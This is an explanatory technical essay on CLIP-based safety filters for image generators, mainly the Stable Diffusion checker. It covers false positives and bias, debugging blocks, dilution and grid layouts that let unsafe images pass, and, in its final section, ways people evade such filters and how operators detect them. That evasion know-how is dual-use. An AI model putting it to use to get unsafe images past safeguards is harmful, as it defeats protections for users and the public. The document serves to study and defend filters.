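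Some of this is expected because LlavaGuard also flags weapons and disasters, which the checker does not. But LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma-2 both cover sexual content and should flag most of what the checker rightly blocks. The checker flagged about 17,700 photographs. Even if all 7,100 repeated flags involved those photographs, no other judge flagged the remaining 60%. The photographs came from a collection whose NSFW scores were all 0.5 or lower, so it probably contained little explicit material. Many of the checker's unmatched flags are therefore likely to be false positives, though only human labels could confirm this.

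High agreement on safe images can be misleading when unsafe images are rare, as they were among the generated images. The checker passed 97.9% of the images that LlavaGuard considered safe, but the other 2.1% came to about 165,000 images, roughly 85% of everything the checker flagged.

Judges that label individual images differently can still rank generators the same way for safety. The same researchers trained one generator on unfiltered data and another on the same data minus every image LlavaGuard flagged. All four judges flagged fewer images from the second generator as unsafe, although their rates for it ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. LlamaGuard-3 had flagged by far the most training images but tied with the checker for the lowest of these rates, so a judge that flags the most images in one set can flag among the fewest in another.

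*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds human labels to such a comparison. Five PhD students labelled 1,000 images from each of two versions of a safeguard, without knowing which version had produced them. They judged 44.1% of the images from the first version unsafe and 15.3% from the second. NudeNet's rates were 29.7% and 16.9%, and ShieldGemma-2's were 43.1% and 12.8%. All three sets of labels showed a lower rate for the second version, but the drop was only 13 percentage points with NudeNet, compared with 29 with the human labels.

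## Why harmless images are blocked

People usually caption a picture with the person, event, website or intended audience rather than a list of what is visible, and CLIP's training associates all these words with it. A harmless image's embedding can be close to that of a forbidden word just because similar images often appear near that word on the web.

### Similarity by association

Suppose websites often print "sexy" beside pictures of an actress. CLIP's training then raises the similarity between that word and pictures of her, including one of her in a winter coat. A concept filter cannot distinguish this similarity from similarity due to nudity, because both raise the same cosine score.

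In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such associations follow the training data. They used classifiers to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in the collection. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often captions with that word accompanied pictures of women rather than men. Then, using a CLIP model trained on the same collection, they compared the word's average cosine similarity to pictures of women with its average similarity to pictures of men.

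Words that appeared mostly with women in the training data were also closer to images of women in CLIP's embedding space. A linear fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation, depending on the set of pictures used. The words described social roles rather than sexual concepts, but nothing in CLIP's training treats sexual words differently. OpenAI has never published the training data for the CLIP model used in the Stable Diffusion checker.

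Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, looked at sexual associations directly. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the picture's cosine with a celebrity's name was as high as possible. They made 100 such pictures per name and ran the Stable Diffusion checker on them. It flagged 94 of the pictures for the actress Dakota Johnson and 7 for George Clooney. They repeated this with CLIP models of the same design but different training data. These are the average numbers of flagged pictures per 100:

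| CLIP model's training data | Five women | Four men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unpublished collection | 66.2 | 14.0 |
| LAION-400M | 36.8 | 11.0 |
| LAION-2B | 17.2 | 10.5 |

The gap between women and men changed with the training data, which suggests that the data largely caused it. Some of the flagged pictures did show nudity, so they are evidence of what CLIP associates with a name rather than of errors by the checker. The models were also smaller than the one the checker uses.

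An ordinary photograph of Johnson is closer to what a filter would receive. The 200 words nearest to the photograph, from a list of 11,913, included several sexual ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about a sixth of the list came from collections of obscene words and body parts, and 200 words picked at random would include some of those.

Only the highest-scoring harmless images reach the threshold, so even a weak association between a group and a blocked concept can cause many more blocks. Suppose harmless pictures of one group have cosines with "nude" that follow a bell curve, with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A threshold of 0.19 is two standard deviations above the average, so 2.3% of the pictures exceed it. If another group's average is 0.16, with the same spread, 6.7% exceed it, which is nearly three times the false positive rate.

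### Donald Trump in a swimming pool

Rando and colleagues did not search for false positives systematically, but they came across an example. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. The blocked pictures they published are not explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", the checker blocked nothing.

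Swimsuits and bare skin cannot fully explain the blocking, since the other prompts included them too. All the published pictures exceeded the threshold for "nsfw". Trump's name or face may have appeared near that tag unusually often in CLIP's training data, for example on message boards that mix politics with pornography, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

Because the sample is only 15 attempts, 8 of them blocked, the 95% confidence interval for the true block rate runs from about 30% to 75%. Rando and colleagues also do not say how many attempts they made with each replacement name. If another name had the same 8-in-15 chance of being blocked, three attempts would all pass about 10% of the time, but 15 attempts would almost never all pass.

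The experiment also doesn't show which part of the picture caused the match. Changing the name in a prompt changes the face but can also change the body, the pose and the framing. To isolate the effect of the face, someone would have to edit only the face in a finished picture.

### Abstract pictures, toys and faulty graphics cards

An image with no person in it can match a sexual concept. Rando and colleagues reproduce two abstract pictures that a Twitter user, Hannu Töyrylä, had shared. Both matched "nude", one also matched "vagina", and each matched a special-care concept. A special-care match makes the thresholds stricter. The pictures might have passed without it, but the published results do not include the similarities needed to tell.

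CLIP's training does not set a fixed level for the similarity score between an image and an unrelated phrase, so an abstract picture can score above the threshold for "nude" even when it matches dozens of harmless phrases better.

Corrupted pictures may be blocked for the same reason. In *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, pventura1976 reported that the checker blocked the images from every prompt, even one for an astronaut riding a horse. The discussion includes a note from another program's website that GTX 16 series graphics cards produce entirely green images. In *Very strict NSFW censor*, Kelmeilia had the same problem with a similar prompt on a newer card and suspected a green image after reading an older discussion. Neither user posted the picture or its similarity scores, so corruption is only a plausible guess. Both turned off the checker, which would not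 repair a corrupted picture.

In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a forum user describes generating pictures of a toy cat. When the user changed the prompt from the cat riding a bicycle to the cat flying a plane, the checker blocked one of the results. Someone replied that the words were close to those used for pornography. But the checker never receives the prompt, so any such association could only have affected the result by changing the picture.

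Krebzonide, in *Safety checker is way too sensitive*, found that the images an online demo blocked were almost identical to one it had allowed. A fixed threshold makes this unavoidable, since one image can score just below it and a near-copy just above. The demo's maintainers refused to remove the checker because they had seen the generator produce explicit images without it.

Such reports cannot show how often the checker is wrong, because people seldom post about correct blocks. Boykis never learned which of the 17 terms her dolphins had resembled. A harmless prompt also does not prove that the picture was harmless. According to CVPR Daily, a magazine for a computer vision conference, the prompt "Asian woman" might unexpectedly lead to a black image. The generator may have drawn nudity in that case, because its training data contained a high share of explicit pictures for some Asian countries.

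### An audit of ordinary photographs

Leu and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by testing classifiers on existing photographs, all of which they treated as harmless. One collection, PASS, contains no people. The other two, COCO and Google's Conceptual Captions (GCC), do, and human annotators had already labelled the people's apparent gender and skin tone. GCC also had labels for age. The audit compared the Stable Diffusion checker with LAION's trained head and with NSFW-CNN, an image classifier that does not use CLIP. This is how many photographs each one blocked:

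| Collection | Photographs | Stable Diffusion checker | LAION's trained head | NSFW-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 11,685 | 131 (1.12%) | 1 (0.01%) | 10 (0.09%) |
| COCO | 11,628 | 144 (1.24%) | 249 (2.14%) | 49 (0.42%) |
| GCC | 11,106 | 520 (4.68%) | 834 (7.51%) | 68 (0.61%) |

The two CLIP-based filters make different kinds of mistakes. The trained head blocked almost no images without people, so its errors depend heavily on people being present. The checker blocked nearly the same share of PASS, which contains no people, as of COCO, so many of its errors must come from objects, scenes or textures.

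Both filters did much worse on GCC, which Google collected from the web automatically with looser rules. Leu and colleagues suggest that GCC contains more pictures resembling NSFW material. They add that some pictures the trained head blocked had a "more sexually explicit tone", so a strict moderator might agree with a few of the blocks.

The rate is in the same range for generated pictures of ordinary things. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) used the dictionary definitions of 26,204 nouns as prompts, with ten pictures for each. The checker blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%. Some of the nouns were sexual, so not all of these were mistakes, but the checker also blocked some pictures for "system clock".

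#### Gender and skin tone

Leu and colleagues used only photographs in which everyone had the same label for the attribute in question. These are the checker's own false positive rates:

| People shown | GCC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.55% | 1.25% |
| Men | 4.11% | 1.24% |
| Lighter skin | 5.19% | 1.59% |
| Darker skin | 1.62% | 0.74% |

In GCC, the checker blocked photographs of women about a third more often than those of men, a difference unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of more than 11,000. In COCO, there was practically no difference. The audit's most alarming result, a gap of 17.9 percentage points between women and men, comes from LAION's trained head, so it is not evidence about fixed concept thresholds. That filter blocked 18.5% of the photographs of women and 0.7% of those of men in GCC, and 5.1% and 0.8% in COCO.

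Skin tone was a stronger signal than gender for the checker in both collections, although Leu and colleagues conclude that it may be the weaker one. The checker blocked people with lighter skin about three times as often as people with darker skin in GCC, and about twice as often in COCO. The rates for darker skin come from only 17 blocked photographs in GCC and 10 in COCO, so the ratios are uncertain. The audit does not explain the gap. The groups may have appeared in different settings or clothing, or CLIP may associate lighter skin more strongly with sexual words. Comparing photographs with the same clothing, pose and background would help separate these explanations.

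Uneven errors matter most when a filter removes images from training data, because the next model then learns from fewer pictures of the affected group. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that a CLIP filter that drops images with low similarity to their captions removed data relating to women, LGBTQ+ identities and non-Western regions at higher rates. A safety filter instead drops images with high similarity to blocked concepts, so the paper's figures don't carry over, but both filters inherit CLIP's associations.

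#### Age

For age, the audit has labels only for GCC:

| Age group | Photographs | Checker's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Children (0–14) | 745 | 9.1% |
| Young people (15–29) | 2,535 | 6.8% |
| Adults (30–64) | 2,980 | 4.0% |
| Seniors (65 and over) | 223 | 5.8% |

According to the audit's text, the checker blocked photographs of young people most often, but the audit's table clearly shows that it blocked photographs of children most often. The text seems to swap the checker's results with those of LAION's trained head, which blocked 12.3% of photographs of young people and 1.2% of photographs of children. The checker's rate for seniors is based on 13 blocked photographs and could easily be as low as its rate for adults.

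The special-care rule may explain part of the high block rate for photographs of children, because it makes the checker stricter with images that resemble such photographs. The trained head has no such rule and blocked few photographs of children, which fits this explanation.

Nobody has tested whether the adjustment caused these blocks. Many of the blocked photographs of children showed babies who were undressed or wearing only nappies, and bare skin could have raised their similarity to "naked" or "naked child" even without the adjustment. Someone with the same photographs could test this by running the checker twice, once with the adjustment fixed at 0, and counting how many blocks disappear.

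#### What the pixel maps showed

Leu and colleagues used a method called RISE to find the part of a photograph that caused a block. RISE hides random parts of the photograph many times and records how the classifier's result changes. A region gets a high importance score if hiding it tends to remove the match. The scores form a map that the researchers can lay over the photograph.

The checker's maps suggested four themes: women's faces, sausages, doughnuts and people eating. Faces mattered less for the checker than for the other two classifiers. When someone was eating, the checker's maps centred on the food, while those for NSFW-CNN centred on the mouth and face. The checker's maps for doughnuts centred on the hole. Only the checker blocked photographs that showed nothing but food.

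Leu and colleagues suspected that some of the hidden concepts referred to things shaped like the food. They described the concepts as unrevealed, but Rando and colleagues had published them in 2022, and the list includes "dick" and "vagina". Shape is a reasonable explanation, but people also use words such as "sausage" and "banana" as sexual slang, and CLIP could have learned the connection from captions. The maps show which part of the picture produced the match but not which concept it matched, and the audit does not report how many errors fell under each theme.

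### Artistic nudity

Nobody would defend blocking a doughnut. With a nude painting, people disagree about whether the block is a mistake at all. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three trained classifiers on 143 artworks that social media platforms had removed, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. None of the three was the Stable Diffusion checker. They also tried a CLIP model with five phrases for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and five for art, such as "Nude Portraiture". It gave each image the label whose phrases were closer overall. These are the shares that each method labelled as unsafe or pornographic:

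| Method | Removed artworks | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with phrases for art | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

Riccio and colleagues count every flagged artwork as a false positive because they assume that artistic nudity belongs on social media. They argue that nudity has a long history in art and that a classifier does not account for the context that gives a work its meaning. *Exposed or Erased* (Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver, 2024) explored the professional, emotional and financial consequences of online censorship through interviews with 14 artists who had experienced it.

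A filter that blocks harmless images may still be working as its operator intends. The operator of a children's drawing app, for example, may want to exclude all nudity, including Renaissance paintings, and a filter with "nude" and "naked" on its list is working correctly when it blocks them. Scholars also disagree about the line between art and pornography. Some consider the two mutually exclusive, while others accept a grey area, and some artists deliberately work in it. Riccio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing how people would classify the same images.

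The three trained classifiers also disagreed with one another on 83 of the 143 removed artworks. They all flagged 5 and all passed 55. Further training on WikiArt nudes and pornography made them more than 95% accurate on new images from those two collections, but they still flagged about 40% of the removed artworks, two thirds of which were photographs or photorealistic drawings. The picture alone may not contain enough information to classify such works.

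The phrases for art helped CLIP flag the fewest artworks, but the tradeoff was that it missed 17% of the pornography, about four times as much as NudeNet. Most of the pornographic images it missed showed women in refined poses and lighting, and none showed intercourse.

The Stable Diffusion checker has no phrases for art, and "nude" may match paintings especially closely because so many have the word in their titles. A builder needs a written rule on artistic nudity before labelling test images, because otherwise the same filter's false positive rate can be high or low depending on who labels the art. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that commercial image services often restrict prompts for artistic nudity.

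### Tracing a block to its cause

The developer first needs to confirm that the filter blocked the image. The Stable Diffusion checker returns "true" for each image it blocks, so if a picture is black and the result is "false", the generator produced it that way. If the result is "true", the developer needs to see the picture as it was before the checker blackened it. If that picture is all green, this suggests a hardware or software fault. If it is explicit, the block was correct.

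If the picture is harmless, the developer then logs all 20 cosines, the exact thresholds, the adjustment and the resulting margins. Rando and colleagues published a notebook that shows which concepts an image matches. The margins help the developer choose a fix. A picture that exceeds a threshold by 0.002 would pass if the threshold were slightly higher. If the margin is 0.05, the threshold would have to rise so far that many unsafe images would pass as well, so it is better to start by rewording the concept.

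Next, the developer changes one element of the picture at a time and runs the checker again. Here is an invented log for an abstract picture with pink curves. The threshold for "little girl" is 0.190, and so is the threshold for "nude":

| Version | Cosine with "little girl" | Cosine with "nude" | Adjustment | Margin for "nude" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.010 | 0.004 | blocked |
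| Background lightened | 0.196 | 0.185 | 0.010 | 0.005 | blocked |
| Pink changed to blue | 0.194 | 0.172 | 0.010 | −0.008 | passes |
| Curves straightened | 0.187 | 0.183 | 0 | −0.007 | passes |

The background has almost no effect. The pink colour raises the similarity to "nude", probably because it resembles skin. Straightening the curves barely changes that similarity but removes the special-care match. Without that match, the original cosine of 0.184 is too low to cause a block. Someone looking only at the verdicts would have concluded that colour and shape mattered in the same way.

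Covering part of a photograph with a patch is a quick way to test whether an object or a face caused the match, but the patch can also change the similarity scores. A black bar, for instance, may raise the similarity to "nsfw" or "uncensored", because people use such bars to censor pictures. Placing the same patch on an unimportant part of the photograph shows how much of the change comes from the patch. The developer should also run the test on the central square that the checker receives, since nothing outside it can have caused the match.

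If no single element of the image accounts for the score, the image may score high with every phrase. The developer can check this by scoring the blocked image and some typical images against a few dozen unrelated phrases, such as "a bicycle" or "a tax form". If the blocked image scores about 0.03 higher than the typical images on these phrases too, the problem is not specific to "nude". If instead "nude" scores high with images of every kind, its concept vector is probably a hub and needs a higher threshold.

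Generated images can also be tested by changing a word in the prompt, as in the Trump experiment. This changes the whole picture, so separating the word's effect from chance takes many attempts. Fifteen pictures per prompt are enough to tell a block rate of 50% from one near zero, but reliably telling 5% from 1% takes about 280.

Once the cause is clear, the developer can try a remedy, such as adding "an abstract painting" as a harmless concept. Almost any relaxation of the filter would unblock the picture, so the developer has to rerun the labelled test images to find out whether the remedy is worth keeping.

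## Why unsafe images pass

Some unsafe images pass because the list has no concept for what they show. The Stable Diffusion checker, for example, has no concept for violence. Other unsafe images pass even though the list has the right concept. The unsafe content may be only a small part of the picture, or its style or layout may lower the similarity score.

### Dilution

CLIP turns the whole picture into one vector, so everything in the picture affects the vector's direction. The vector lies close to the vector for "nude" when a nude figure fills the frame, but if the same figure is one detail in a crowded room, the vector also reflects the furniture and the other people. This lowers its similarity to "nude", an effect called dilution.

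In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out where the vector of a picture with two objects should lie to be close to the vectors of both objects and far from those of all other objects. If the vectors of all possible objects roughly sum to zero, the best position is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1. This position is halfway between the two vectors, so it matches neither perfectly.

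The same idea gives a rough estimate of dilution. Suppose the unsafe part of a picture would have a cosine of 0.26 with a concept if it stood alone, the rest of the picture would have 0.12, and the two parts have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. If the unsafe part makes up a share w of the mix, then

cosine = (0.26w + 0.12(1 − w)) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2 × 0.6 × w(1 − w))

The top is the weighted average of the two cosines. The bottom is the length of the mixed vector, which is less than 1 because its two parts point in different directions. With a threshold of 0.19:

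| Unsafe share | Weighted average | Length | Cosine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.260 | blocked |
| 50% | 0.190 | 0.894 | 0.212 | blocked |
| 25% | 0.155 | 0.922 | 0.168 | passes |
| 10% | 0.134 | 0.963 | 0.139 | passes |

The filter stops blocking once the unsafe share falls below about 37%, although the unsafe part itself is the same in every row.

Lowering the threshold to 0.165 would catch the picture with a 25% share, but it would also block many more harmless pictures. If harmless pictures have an average cosine of 0.15 with the concept and a standard deviation of 0.02, the false positive rate would rise from 2.3% to about 23%.

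Treating the embedding as a weighted sum is a simplification. CLIP's image network mixes information from all parts of the picture in each of its 24 layers, so no part has a fixed vector or weight. An object that covers a quarter of the picture may contribute more or less than a quarter to the embedding.

### Number, size and position

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in real photographs from COCO. They calculated each photograph's cosine with the names of the objects in it, and the average fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the average was about the same as that between those names and images of random noise. At that point, a threshold low enough to catch a typical object would also block much of the noise. Objects in crowded photographs also tend to be smaller, so the result does not separate the effect of number from that of size.

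Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of object size in *CLIP Under the Microscope*. They used 3D software to create scenes with one large object and several small ones, then searched for the single-object picture closest to each scene. With OpenAI's CLIP and four objects per scene, the closest picture showed the large object 65% of the time. They also compared COCO photographs with the names of the objects, which is closer to what a concept filter does. The largest object's name ranked first 51% of the time, and the smallest object's name 10%.

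Their explanation is that a large object covers more of the patches the network divides the picture into. They measured how much attention the whole-picture vector gave each object and found that larger objects received more. *DetailCLIP* (2022) also found that CLIP became worse at retrieving pictures from a description as the objects in them got smaller.

An object's position in the image also affects how well CLIP recognises it. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. CLIP had to choose from four descriptions, only one of which named both the object and the furniture. ViT-L/14, the version in the Stable Diffusion checker, was right 94.2% of the time when the object was near the centre and 76.7% when it was not.

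The photographs may also have differed in other ways, such as how large the object appeared. In artificial pictures where the object was always the same size, the gap for ViT-L/14 was much smaller, 30.5% against 26.0%. Position therefore probably explains only part of the larger gap.

CLIP loses much of this information at the end of its processing. Chew and colleagues found that vectors for individual patches still reflected objects near the edge that had almost vanished from the whole-picture vector. They tried two fixes that need no retraining. Changing how the last layer distributes its attention raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on off-centre objects by only 0.6 percentage points. Drawing red boxes around objects did not change off-centre accuracy and reduced accuracy on centred objects from 94.2% to 87.6%.

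CLIP's training on captions may add to the problem, because captions tend to omit background details. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) trained simple classifiers to recognise objects from the vector for the whole image. They were right almost every time if the caption mentioned the object, but 87% of the time if it did not. Classifiers that used the vectors for the object's own region were right 93% of the time on unmentioned objects.

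These classifiers show that an image embedding can retain information even when its cosine with a phrase is low. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports a similar result for crowded scenes. Simple classifiers trained on image embeddings identified the attributes of particular objects with about 0.9 accuracy when there were two objects and about 0.6 when there were many, which is still well above chance. A trained classifier may therefore catch some diluted content that a concept threshold misses.

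Rando and colleagues found that adding unrelated detail to a scene made the Stable Diffusion checker less reliable at blocking nudity. This dilution also affects newer filters. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, by Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images in a collection with varied harmless surroundings.

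### Artistic style and grid layouts

An image can pass the filter even when unsafe content fills the whole picture. Artistic styles and grid layouts were common among the misclassified generated images in *UnsafeBench*, and Qu and colleagues tested whether these features caused the errors.

One study began with 40 photographs, half sexual and half violent, that the classifiers had already labelled correctly. It used Stable Diffusion to make six versions of each photograph in the style of an oil painting, from barely changed to strongly changed. It also made three grid versions of each, with 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 smaller images. Discarding cases in which the editing had altered the content left 17 originals and 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and as the grid gained cells.

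The test has two weaknesses. It included only photographs that the classifiers had got right, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Some may have been borderline cases that the classifiers would have got wrong after almost any change. The sample is also small, with no more than 17 originals for any classifier, so a single photograph could change a classifier's accuracy by about six percentage points or more.

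This test covered LAION's trained head, NudeNet and Q16, but not the Stable Diffusion checker. The checker may well have the same weakness, because it uses CLIP embeddings, as the trained head and Q16 do. Its lower F1 score on generated sexual images is consistent with this. But Qu and colleagues examined its missed images together with those of NudeNet and the trained head, so their analysis does not show how often style or layout caused the checker's misses.

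There is also reason to expect the checker to do better on paintings than the three classifiers, which Qu and colleagues chose because their developers had trained them only on real-world images. The checker compares images with words, and an oil-painting style could raise an image's similarity to "nude" because that word often appears in the titles of paintings. Running the checker on the 153 variations and logging the cosines would show whether it does better.

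Unsafe content is more likely to pass in a grid. The checker shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell of a 4 × 4 grid is only 56 pixels wide. ViT-L/14 divides that cell into 16 patches, compared with 256 for a full picture. Grids that combine different pictures also dilute the unsafe content. If one cell of a 3 × 3 grid is unsafe, it makes up about 11% of the picture, which gives a cosine of only 0.14 in the earlier example.

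Commercial filters can also misclassify generated images. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30.4% of AI-generated sexual images, and 98.2% of its flags were correct. Amazon's Rekognition flagged 70.7%, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct. The study suggests the developers probably trained these tools mainly on real photographs. OpenAI's Moderation API did much better in the test by Leng and colleagues, but that test measured agreement on a mixed set of images, which can be high even when a filter misses many images of one kind.

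### Checking regions separately

When an unsafe image passes, the builder can crop it to the unsafe part and recompute the cosines. If the crop's score exceeds the threshold, the rest of the image probably diluted the original score. If it doesn't, the concept phrase may fit the content poorly, or the image's style may have lowered the score.

The obvious remedy is to check parts of every image separately, as Rando and colleagues suggested. The filter cuts the picture into regions, embeds each one, and blocks the picture if any region matches a concept. Suppose the unsafe part from the earlier example covers 10% of a picture, and its share of a view is the same as the area it covers:

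| View | Unsafe share | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 10% | 0.139 |
| A quarter of the picture, with all of the unsafe part | 40% | 0.196 |
| A ninth of the picture, with all of the unsafe part | 90% | 0.255 |
| A ninth of the picture, with a quarter of the unsafe part | 22.5% | 0.163 |

The last row shows why a fixed grid of regions is not enough. If the unsafe part lies where four regions meet, each region contains only a quarter of it and all four pass. Overlapping regions reduce this risk but require more checks.

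Checking smaller regions also preserves more detail. A quarter of a 512 by 512 picture keeps about 77% of its pixels when the checker shrinks it, compared with 19% for the whole picture.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, tested random crops on ordinary objects. For each object, they used the higher of the whole picture's score and the best crop's score minus a small penalty. The penalty made it harder for one misleading crop to decide the result. On COCO, this raised mean average precision, a measure of how well pictures with an object rank above those without it, from 64.9% to 70.6%. On another dataset, the gains levelled off at about 20 crops.

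This is encouraging for a filter, but the test measured rankings of everyday objects and not how many unsafe images exceeded a threshold.

#### The cost in computation

Checking 20 crops as well as the whole picture means running CLIP's image network 21 times instead of once. Checking every possible region would be impractical. *DetailCLIP* notes that the number of regions grows with the fourth power of the picture's width, because a rectangle depends on the positions of two corners. A 224-by-224-pixel picture contains about 635 million rectangles.

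Another option is to let an object detector choose the regions. In *VModA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one model to name the objects in a picture and another to locate them. A vision-language model then examines the whole picture and each region. When they gave it only the regions, its output often included guesses about what lay outside them. They solved this by giving it the full picture with the region marked, next to an enlarged copy of the region.

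A concept filter cannot use that solution, because it classifies each crop using only that crop's embedding. The method is also slow, because the model generates ten answers for the whole picture and ten for each region, so a picture with five regions needs 60. Bao and colleagues skipped the region check for memes to save time.

The full system, using GPT-4o, correctly classified 98.5% of pornographic and neutral images, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4o alone. The system has several steps besides the region check, so this gain doesn't measure what the region check adds.

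Cosines between the concept vectors and the network's patch vectors are unreliable, though they would take less computation because the network runs only once. Kang and colleagues found that the word for an object often has a low cosine with the patches that contain it. Averaging the patch vectors doesn't work either, according to Chew and colleagues, because CLIP's training fitted the final projection only to the whole-picture vector.

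Kang and colleagues instead trained a small network to read the full table of cosines between patches and words. On one test of spatial relations, its accuracy was 63.7%, against 30.5% for the CLIP model it was built on. But accuracy at recognising flower types fell from 67.7% to 43.7%. They did not test it on unsafe content, and a filter built this way would need training data as well as a list of phrases.

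#### The cost in false positives

Extra regions add false positives just as extra concepts do. If each view wrongly matched 1% of harmless images, independently of the others, 21 views would wrongly block 19% of harmless images. The real figure would probably be lower, because overlapping regions tend to produce the same false matches.

Crops also create new false positives. A close-up of a bare shoulder may match "nude" more closely than the full photograph, which shows someone in a summer dress. The builder therefore has to measure the false-positive rate for crops separately from the rate for whole pictures.

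A higher threshold for crops helps, with much the same effect as the penalty that Chen and colleagues used. At a crop threshold of 0.22, the region in the table with a 90% unsafe share still exceeds the threshold, but the one with a 40% share no longer does. Catching small unsafe details at that threshold requires crops that fit them closely, and therefore more crops. The builder can set the crop threshold using the same kind of limit as before, on how many harmless pictures have at least one matching crop.

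A two-stage check reduces computation by embedding the whole picture first and examining regions only if the cosine is, for example, between 0.15 and 0.19. But the picture with a 10% unsafe share scores 0.139 and would never reach the second stage, so the check would miss the images in which unsafe content is most diluted.

### Giving unsafe content more weight

Rando and colleagues also suggested retraining CLIP so that explicit content influences the image's embedding more. If retraining doubled the weight of the unsafe part in the earlier example, a picture with a 25% unsafe share would behave like one with a 40% share. Its cosine would rise from 0.168 to 0.196, and the filter would block it.

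This approach needs only one pass through the image network per picture, so checking an image takes no more computation than before. Most of the work comes beforehand, in collecting unsafe images for training and resetting every threshold after training.

The retrained network would probably also give more weight to harmless content that looks unsafe. Suppose a marble statue has a cosine of 0.23 with "nude" and makes up 40% of a museum photograph, with the other numbers as before. The photograph scores 0.182 and passes. If the network doubles the statue's weight, the score rises to 0.204 and the filter blocks the photograph. Preventing this requires training data with many harmless lookalikes, both alone and in busy scenes.

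## Deliberate evasion and the secrecy of the concept list

Dilution, artistic styles and grid layouts can let an unsafe image through accidentally, but some people also try to evade the filter deliberately. How well the filter can stop them depends on their access. A user of a hosted service sees only whether the filter blocked an image, while someone who has downloaded the filter can compute every score. Someone who runs an open image generator on their own computer can run it without the filter.

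### A user who sees only the verdict

On a hosted service, the operator keeps the vectors and thresholds private, records every attempt, and can change the filter without telling anyone. The user learns only whether each attempt was blocked.

The main danger is persistence. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

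1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Rando and colleagues found a diluted prompt that got explicit content past the Stable Diffusion checker about half the time. At that rate, four attempts have a 94% chance of at least one success, so no practical limit on attempts would help. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, so a limit would make a real difference.

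Some hosted services report rates in that lower range. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images. For one of the two models, 0.52% of the sexual prompts led to an unsafe image that the service would have shown. The published percentages are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts, so the true rate on such prompts could be nearly 3%. The service checks requests and images with language and reasoning models instead of cosine thresholds. OpenAI fixed the test prompts in advance, and a person who adapts each attempt to the last result may succeed more often. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6.

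An operator can also try to detect attempts to find a way past the filter. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences that seem designed to find an evasion. They also devised a class of attacks against such defences. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design. The system extracts features from each new query, compares them with those of stored queries, and rejects the query or bans the account if any stored query is too similar. Blacklight, one such system, reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

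Later attacks got past Blacklight, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). Defences like Blacklight can also flag harmless series of similar images, such as stills from a security camera. This would be a bigger problem for an image generator, because people routinely rerun a prompt with small changes until they like the picture. Repeated blocks on similar requests are better evidence of evasion than similarity alone.

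Another defence flags accounts that send many queries close to the classifier's decision boundary. It suits a concept filter, which already computes how far each image is from each threshold. If harmless pictures have an average cosine similarity of 0.15 with a concept and a standard deviation of 0.02, about 2.8% of them fall within 0.005 of a threshold of 0.19. An account with 30% of its pictures in that band would be worth reviewing.

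Someone with several accounts can spread the attempts among them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests making disposable accounts harder to get, for example by verifying identity or payment details, and notes that switching between accounts may itself create suspicious patterns. Verification reduces honest users' privacy somewhat, and that loss is easier to justify for a service that generates realistic pictures of people than for one that draws cartoons.

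### A person who has the filter's weights

Someone who downloads the checker can test any number of images in private. The program also computes the exact margins, which show whether a change has brought an image closer to passing even if the filter still blocks it.

Every standard copy of the checker uses the same fixed, public vectors and thresholds, so all copies classify a given image the same way. An evasion method that works on one copy therefore works on every other copy until its deployer replaces the filter. A private concept list makes the target less exact, but the CLIP image network behind it is still public.

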